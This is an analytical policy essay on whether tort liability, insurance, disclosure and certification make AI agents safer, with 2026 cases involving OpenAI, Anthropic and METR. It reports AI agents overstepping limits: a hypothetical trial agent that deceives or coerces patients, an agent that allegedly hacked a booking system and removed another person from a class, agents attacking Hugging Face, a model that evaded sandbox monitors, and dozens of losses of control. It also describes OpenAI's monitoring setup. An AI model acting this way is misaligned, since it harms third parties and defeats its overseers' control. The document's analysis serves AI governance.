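Law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to charge companies for catastrophic risks before any catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he proposes strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous abilities, and a new kind of punitive damages. Courts would add these damages to awards for smaller, related harms to cover uninsurable risks, meaning possible harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards.

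Weil gives an example in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. An AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces patients into joining. Some of them fall ill and sue. Weil regards this as a lucky warning, because the system revealed its misalignment without causing a catastrophe. Each patient's punitive damages would be

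*S* = *N* × (*C<sub>P</sub>* / *C<sub>T</sub>*) × (*E<sub>P</sub>* / *E<sub>A</sub>*)

Here *N* is the expected uninsurable harm at the time the developer trained or released the system. *C<sub>P</sub>* is the patient's ordinary compensation, and *C<sub>T</sub>* is the total compensable harm expected from the system. *E<sub>P</sub>* measures how far precautions against this patient's injury would also reduce the uninsurable risk. It is 1 if halving the risk of the injury would also halve the uninsurable risk. *E<sub>A</sub>* is the average of that measure across all compensable harms.

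Suppose the system had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the expected loss, *N*, is $100 million. Expected injuries to patients total $20 million, and one patient's injury accounts for $1 million of that, or 5%. If precautions against that injury would reduce the catastrophic risk by an average amount, the patient receives 5% of *N*, or $5 million, in punitive damages, as well as $1 million in compensation. If they would reduce the risk only 40% as much, the punitive award falls to $2 million.

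The formula lowers punitive damages for deeper fixes but not for superficial ones. If the developer had staff telephone every patient to confirm consent, it might halve the injuries and save $10 million in compensation, but it would still owe the full $100 million in punitive damages once patients sued. If it halved the catastrophic risk by training the model to be less deceptive, it would save $50 million. No existing legal route rewards that work so directly.

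The main practical difficulty is estimating *N*. If one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 100,000 and another at one in ten million, their estimates of *N* are $100 million and $1 million. Weil suggests using model evaluations that look for signs such as deception and resistance to shutdown. But evaluations are less reliable when models detect that they are being tested.

The proposal would also require a large change in the law. Weil acknowledges that courts have never based punitive damages on harm that didn't happen, and he thinks legislation is the more likely route. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) adds that such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process, that harms linked to uninsurable risks may be hard to find, and that a verdict would be too indirect a signal for developers to know what to fix. It recommends government insurance with risk-based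 premiums instead.

Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that some catastrophes may come without a smaller accident first, leaving no lawsuit in which to award the damages. He also accepts that companies might work hard to eliminate the small accidents but do little about the large risk, so he says courts should pay close attention to *E<sub>P</sub>*.

Ramakrishnan questions whether strict liability is necessary. Weil says under current law, a claimant can't win by arguing that a careful developer wouldn't have released the model at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees, citing *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He also found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. The developers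 said they had taken reasonable precautions.

### Matching the engineering to the law

The strengths in this table are rough judgements, since courts have ruled on very few agent safeguards.

| Engineering work | Main legal routes | Incentive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gates | Deception, negligence, product liability | Strong for injuries, weak for lost money | Liability caps and the economic loss rule |
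| Permission limits | Deception, negligence, product liability | Strong for injuries, weak for lost money | Customers may loosen them |
| Isolation | Negligence, public nuisance | Fairly strong after a serious escape | Minor escapes rarely lead to lawsuits |
| Monitoring | Deception, negligence | Moderate | An ignored alarm proves knowledge |
| Logs | Negligence, FTC enforcement | Moderate | Logs help claimants too |
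| Incident response | Negligence, reporting statutes | Moderate | A report can prompt a lawsuit |
| Pre-release testing | Substantiation, negligence | Moderate | Bad results become evidence |
| Honest reporting | Deception, securities law, False Claims Act | Strong for accuracy, weak for disclosure | Vendors can often stay silent |
| Interpretability | None directly | Weak | Competitors share the benefit |
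| Training against deception | Negligence, in principle | Weak | Claimants struggle to show what better training would have done |

Liability works best when a failure is visible and an engineer can name the missing part. In the hospital agent's overdose, for example, the patient knows about the injury and the missing dose limit is easy to describe. Approval gates and permission limits fit this pattern well. Isolation fits it too, but Ramakrishnan notes that product liability covers only products a company sells or distributes, so it wouldn't apply to an escape from an internal test. A claimant would have to rely on negligence or nuisance instead.

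Liability has a more complicated effect on monitoring, logging and testing, because they create evidence that can help or hurt a company. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* advises companies that use AI to keep test records, monitoring logs, evidence of human oversight and audit trails, since these can prove reasonable care. But the same records can prove that a company knew about a danger and ignored it. Good records therefore help a company most, and do most for safety, when it acts on what they show, but a company that doesn't intend to fix anything is better off without them.

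Liability is much less likely to make vendors fix a model's hidden tendencies. Axios describes an Australian user who asked an agent for a place in a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. Hardly anyone would sue over such a small loss, and the vendor could respond cheaply by blocking that booking site. But the incident might show that the model breaks rules when a task is blocked, as OpenAI's agents did, and the same tendency could do far more damage in a bank or a hospital.

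A developer would probably need better training and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) to find and remove the tendency. Ordinary damages give developers almost no incentive to do this work when the only harm so far is that one person missed a fitness class. Even after a larger accident, claimants would struggle to identify a better training method.

Competitors also benefit from this research without paying for it. Weil explains that many companies can use the same safety idea at once and that such ideas are hard to keep secret, so markets produce too few of them. He suggests prizes and public subsidies, because liability alone can't solve this problem.

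Ramakrishnan proposes changing negligence law so that, if a model did something that would be a crime or deliberate wrong if a person did it, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The developer could still argue that it had been careful. The change would help because claimants would no longer need to identify the better training method, and developers would have a reason to use any method that reduced such behaviour. Claimants would still have to show that the model caused them a loss.

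For now, a developer can often reduce its liability more cheaply by putting strong controls around a deceptive model than by making the model honest. This is sensible while the controls work, but less so as models get better at evading monitors. Mythos 5.2 evaded monitors in AISI's weakest sandbox.

### How liability can make safety worse

Besides encouraging vaguer claims, liability can discourage testing. Ramakrishnan points out that test results can help claimants prove causation and expose the company to punitive damages by showing what it knew. Once the payment vendor had measured its agent's failure rate, it would have to pay for the gate or keep selling a product it knew was faulty. AI developers also face far fewer regulatory demands for tests or disclosure than makers of many other dangerous products.

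Strict liability wouldn't remove this problem, because evidence of causation would still help claimants. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model for anyone to download or to offer access through its own servers. Access through the servers leaves logs, but if criminals download the model and use it in a cyberattack, the victims may never be able to prove which model was used. The developer may therefore face less liability for publishing the model, even though that is riskier. Negligence law partly offsets this, since publishing the model could itself be careless.

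Lawyers can also keep companies from learning after an accident. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) reports that after some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked. This avoids creating evidence of negligence, but the company may not find out what to fix.

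Liability can also make products too restrictive. Suppose a stricter approval gate would prevent another $150,000 of losses a year but delay 20,000 legitimate payments, with each delay costing the customer $20 in staff time, or $400,000 in total. A vendor liable for bad payments but not for delays might still install the gate. Customers would notice the delays and complain, but a developer faces less pressure to avoid excessive restrictions when the lost benefits would have gone to outsiders. For example, a model that finds security flaws helps defenders as well as attackers, and its developer can't charge everyone whose computer is safer as a result. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability partly because courts can take such benefits into account.

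Finally, companies may adopt safeguards mainly for show. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) warns that insurers may respond to greater liability by requiring symbolic measures that make lawsuits easier to defend but don't make AI safer. For example, the payment vendor could add a warning that an employee must click through before each of 300 approvals a day. The warning would help the vendor blame the employee but would probably prevent very few bad payments.

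### Remedies and their critics

**Mandatory disclosure** prevents companies from saying nothing. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer it to greater liability because regulators and insurers need data on incidents and on which safeguards work. Kierans and colleagues propose safety documentation modelled on the rules for nuclear energy, aviation software and healthcare. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and undergo outside audits. Developers must keep each unredacted audit report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterwards, according to DLA Piper (2026).

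CSIS worries that such audits could become paperwork, because Illinois doesn't license auditors, set standards for their independence or give their findings any legal effect. The point about independence seems overstated, since DLA Piper says the law requires auditors to be independent and suitably experienced. A more basic limit is that a company can't disclose a danger it never looked for. To give companies a financial reason to look, Ramakrishnan suggests making them pay extra damages if they failed to discover and disclose a harm, or hadn't hired independent investigators. He doubts even this would be enough, and wants independent experts to have legal power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he had argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, but he changed his mind as models gained dangerous abilities.

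**Safe harbours** protect companies from lawsuits if they meet a standard. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies overseen by government certify developers that volunteer, and that certified developers be protected from liability when customers misuse their models. The payment vendor would gain little from this, because its problem is a faulty approval check, not misuse. An Ohio bill goes further by presuming that certified companies are not liable for the kinds of harm their certificate covers. To overcome that presumption, a claimant would need clear and convincing evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as lying to the certifier.

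Pillsbury describes an early version of California's Senate Bill 813 that similarly gave certified developers a defence in lawsuits over injury and property damage. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, 2026, along with another that creates a register of AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes criteria for choosing verification organisations but doesn't mention the defence. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills because California would have its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing.

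According to CSIS, Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers, much as banks chose the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that certifiers would need a public licence and their staff couldn't own shares in the companies they check. These rules would help, but certifiers would still depend on developers for fees. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this model of certification, funded CSIS's report, and Ball is a fellow at Fathom.

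The value of a safe harbour also depends on what the certifier tests. If the certifier approved the payment agent after 1,000 payments without a failure, the vendor could gain protection from liability while its customers kept losing $3 million a year. A safe harbour that required a separate approval gate would protect customers much better.

**Protected incident reports** would encourage companies to share mistakes they might otherwise keep secret. CSIS recommends copying a US aviation programme, run by NASA since 1976, that removes names from reports and gives people who file them limited protection from penalties. Pilots and air traffic controllers submit tens of thousands of reports a year. A similar programme could collect incidents like the fitness class hack, which are too small for a lawsuit but may reveal a serious flaw. CSIS would make it compulsory to report severe incidents in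 healthcare and critical infrastructure, and suggests that legislation could keep reports out of lawsuits. That would deprive victims of evidence unless they could still obtain the underlying logs. Buyers also couldn't use anonymous reports to identify which vendor to avoid.

Insurers could set **safety standards** and charge lower premiums to companies that meet them. Trout, who now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, compares AI insurers with a fire insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood and so benefits whenever one house becomes less likely to burn. An insurer covering many AI companies would have more reason than any one of them to pay for safety research. It could also test an agent by attacking it before agreeing to cover it.

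Schwarcz and Wolff are sceptical because cyber insurers relied on questionnaires that didn't show how well safeguards worked, and mostly set premiums by a company's revenue or industry. Trout replies that insurers now scan customers' systems continuously, and that even crude premiums can slow reckless growth if they rise with the amount of AI a company deploys. But a premium based on revenue alone would give the payment vendor no reason to build its gate.

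Insurance also depends on vendors being liable for harm. *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025), published by the Institute for Law & AI, criticises a draft report by a California policy working group for suggesting that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. If a contract or the economic loss rule protects a vendor from most claims, the vendor has little liability to insure, and an insurer has little reason to care whether the approval gate works.

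## Evidence on whether liability makes products safer

AI agents are too new for anyone to have measured how liability affects their safety. The closest evidence comes from data security, privacy seals and medical devices, where researchers have had years of lawsuits, accidents and new laws to study.

### Laws that make companies report data breaches

The first law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal data took effect in California in 2003. By the end of 2009, 45 states had such laws. Companies now had to pay for notices after a breach and often lost some of their reputation, so lawmakers hoped they would spend more on security.

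States adopted data breach disclosure laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, did this with identity theft complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. They used 800 observations, one per state per half-year, and controlled for lasting differences between states and for national trends. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 5.7% on average, or 6.1% in the published version. An earlier version, with data only to 2007, put the effect at 2%, according to Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

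Complaints are a rough measure of identity theft, because many victims never complain and, in one survey, 56% of victims did not know how the thief had got their data. The result also doesn't show that companies improved their security, because people who received a notice could have reduced identity theft themselves by freezing their credit or closing their accounts.

*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question "far from settled" and cites Telang's own view that there is little evidence either way. A newer study by Aniket Kesari compares states that adopted a breach notification law with weighted combinations of states that had not. According to Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, Kesari argues that a single average effect hides too much because the laws differ in who must be notified, who can enforce them and how likely harm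 must be before notice is required. Raviv Murciano-Goroff studied companies' behaviour directly, using records of their web server software, and found that California's law led companies there to run only slightly newer versions.

Lawsuits may encourage companies to choose cheaper responses over better security. In a 2014 study of about 230 federal suits over data breaches, Romanosky, David Hoffman and Acquisti found that the odds of a lawsuit were six times lower if the company had offered victims free credit monitoring. Companies that offer monitoring may differ in other ways, but offering it costs much less than rebuilding a network. In 2016 Romanosky estimated that a typical cyber incident cost a company less than $200,000, or about 0.4% of its annual revenue, which would not justify a large increase in security spending.

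The effect of FTC orders is harder to measure because the agency issues few of them, mostly to companies that have just been through a scandal and might have improved anyway. But Twitter's second case shows that a company can break an order for years.

If a notification law for agents reduced losses by 6%, the payment vendor's customers would save $180,000 of the $3 million they lose each year, while the approval gate would save them $2.7 million. Current AI laws could have an even smaller effect. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services but exempts the reports from public-records requests, so the people at risk can't use them to protect themselves.

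Disclosure has worked better where buyers could understand it at a glance. Romanosky and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Jin and Leslie, who found that publishing restaurants' hygiene grades raised inspection scores and reduced foodborne illness. But public inspectors graded those restaurants, while most agent vendors test their own products and choose which results to publish.

### The TRUSTe privacy seal

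An outside certifier could give buyers of agents something like a hygiene grade, if it is strict. TRUSTe, founded as a nonprofit in 1997, sold seals to websites that met its privacy standards. Edelman, in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, checked more than 500,000 popular websites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites for problems such as spam and unwanted software. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the sites with a TRUSTe seal as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the others.

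In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman still found the difference when he looked only at complex commercial sites. He attributes it to adverse selection, because a dubious site gains more from a seal than a well-known shop does, and TRUSTe did little to verify that applicants deserved one. The seal attracted bad sites but did not necessarily make any site worse. BBBOnline, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, seemed to certify better-than-average sites.

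Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed. A more serious weakness of his findings is that SiteAdvisor's ratings measured different things from the privacy practices TRUSTe certified. TRUSTe (2006) disputed the findings, saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every site that passed had to change something before getting its seal.

Those figures describe TRUSTe's checks before it issued a seal. TRUSTe also told the public that it recertified every company each year, but in 2014 the FTC accused it of skipping more than 1,000 of these recertifications between 2006 and 2013. It also let customers keep calling it a nonprofit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the FTC's case, eight years after Edelman first published his results. In 2017 it paid New York another $100,000 over its checks of children's websites.

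Agents change often, so a certificate for one could become outdated much faster than a privacy seal. AIUC-1, the agent standard linked to insurance, requires repeated tests, which should help. But TRUSTe, which issued privacy seals, was paid by the companies it certified, and eWEEK called this a conflict of interest. A certifier paid by agent vendors would have the same conflict.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a way to reduce this conflict. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to change this for some factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. A state that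 licenses AI auditors could copy these rules, although an agent's failure rate is harder to recheck than a factory's emissions.

### Medical implants and device lawsuits

Liability can also drive companies out of a market. Around 1990, patients sued over jaw implants that had broken down. The manufacturer, Vitek, went bankrupt, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont generally won in court, but defending itself cost far more than it had earned from the implants. DuPont and other suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

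Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after this change. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others, while the suppliers' patenting of polymers did not change significantly. Patent counts don't show whether patients would have been better off with the missing implants, some of which might have been dangerous. In 1998, Congress gave suppliers special protection from lawsuits over implants.

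The same economists studied lawsuits over medical devices more broadly in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2024). Litigation appeared to lead companies to develop safer devices. They report that it also reduced launches of new devices in the affected category, but not in other categories, and did not slow companies' patenting.

Lawsuits usually follow accidents, and an accident can make a company improve its product even if nobody sues. Galasso and Luo partly address this problem by using changes in the rules on public accident data and on when federal law blocks state claims. These changes made lawsuits more or less likely for reasons unrelated to any one company's safety record. This analysis confirmed their main findings on innovation, but they are more tentative about the safety gain. In a separate study of CT scanners, they found that manufacturers developed more ways to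 reduce radiation after news reports of overdoses in 2009, so bad publicity can have a similar effect.

The two results are compatible because device makers and material suppliers had different options. A device maker earns its money from the device and can redesign it. DuPont earned almost nothing from jaw implants and had no control over their design, so its cheapest precaution was to stop selling Teflon for them.

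Some AI developers could be in DuPont's position. Suppose a developer earns $50,000 a year by supplying the model for the hospital's medication agent and has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 million after an overdose. Its expected liability is $100,000 a year, twice what it earns, so it would have to raise its price or ban medical uses. The agent's vendor, which might earn $5 million a year from hospitals, would have good reason to add a dose limit and stay in the market. But a model developer can make its product safer in ways that a Teflon supplier can't, so liability might still improve the model. If the developer did leave the market, the vendor might switch to a free model with weaker safeguards.

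### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face attack

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, required stronger sandboxes for code that models write, and cut more of its riskier work off from the internet, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also extended monitoring to all training and tests in which its stronger models use tools. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

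In training, OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that reward a model for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible, and building exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. Ordinary damages give companies little reason to do this kind of work, so OpenAI probably has other motives as well.

| Date in 2026 | What developers did | Legal and political events |
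|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI pauses some research use of its models | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| August | OpenAI announces stronger isolation, monitoring and training | Fifteen attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve evidence |
| September | Anthropic promises stronger outside assessment | California announces an investigation; companies sign the White House accord; a nonprofit sues OpenAI |
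| October | Anthropic announces inside access for METR | Eight more states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT |
| November | METR publishes its first findings from this access | Four nonprofits sue five developers; California sues OpenAI |

OpenAI announced most of its changes before anyone had sued over the attack. The first such lawsuit came on September 29, and California served its subpoena the next day, according to Xinhua. In July, OpenAI's lawyers could have foreseen lawsuits, so fear of liability may still have contributed. But the company attributes the changes to the attack itself and to early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. It doesn't mention pressure from customers, though bad publicity could have made customers harder to keep.

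The cost of OpenAI's investigation also suggests that the company had motives beyond avoiding fines. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. California's maximum penalty could be much lower or much higher than that, depending on how the court counts violations.

OpenAI's conduct before July is better evidence about liability. The company already monitored many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack. It later found that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. Negligence and consumer law applied to OpenAI throughout, but the threat of liability was not enough to make it monitor these tests.

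It's too early to say whether OpenAI's changes work. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that new cases of agents exceeding their instructions came to light every week or two from late August to mid-October. Some may have happened before the changes, and closer monitoring would also find incidents that the company previously missed.

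### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it was giving staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, including customer data, details of how the models are built, and communications protected by attorney–client privilege. Anthropic decides what falls into these categories. The last one could matter in a lawsuit, because METR could not publish privileged advice about a safety failure. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, without revealing what was removed.

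Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) connects the arrangement with a promise the company made in September and with the White House accord, but the work started before either. METR staff were at Anthropic from August 12, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), three months before the nonprofits sued Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with several companies from before the summer's incidents. The lawsuits therefore can't have started this kind of cooperation, though the FTC's investigation and Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public may have made the company keener to expand it.

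METR's first results show both the value and the limits of this access. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version put the best estimate just below two but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out much of its uncertainty. An outside reader found this within months, without a lawsuit. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

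The public can't check much of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to avoid helping competitors. METR took no payment for this work and is funded by donations, so it doesn't have TRUSTe's conflict of interest. But it needs companies to keep giving it access, and it acknowledges that this affected the design of its earlier pilot, in which companies could withdraw quietly. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority to be there and METR does not.

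### Whether safety claims have become vaguer

There is little evidence so far that the 2026 lawsuits have made developers' claims vaguer. OpenAI had promised not to release a model that presented more than a "medium" risk, but it loosened that promise in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the company would now consider releasing a high-risk model with appropriate safeguards, and even a critical-risk one if a competitor had already released something similar. The lawsuits can't explain this change, because it came more than a year before the attack that led to them.

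OpenAI's statements about monitoring became more specific after the attack. California describes the company's earlier assurances as "constant oversight." In its August announcement, OpenAI specified which models it monitors, what the system looks for and how quickly staff should respond. A court could fairly easily compare these details with the company's records.

The new statements are also carefully worded. OpenAI "aims" to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding a problem, and staff are "expected" to pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. The company could miss both targets without making either statement false. Agents as fast as those that attacked Hugging Face could do considerable damage even if OpenAI met both targets.

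Better evidence of limited disclosure comes from California's complaint. According to Xinhua's report on the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators. The two figures may be based on different definitions, and they don't show that OpenAI disclosed less because of the lawsuits. But they suggest that an official investigation can obtain information that a company would not publish voluntarily. OpenAI had said nothing publicly about the undisclosed incidents, so it had made no statement about them that a court could find false.
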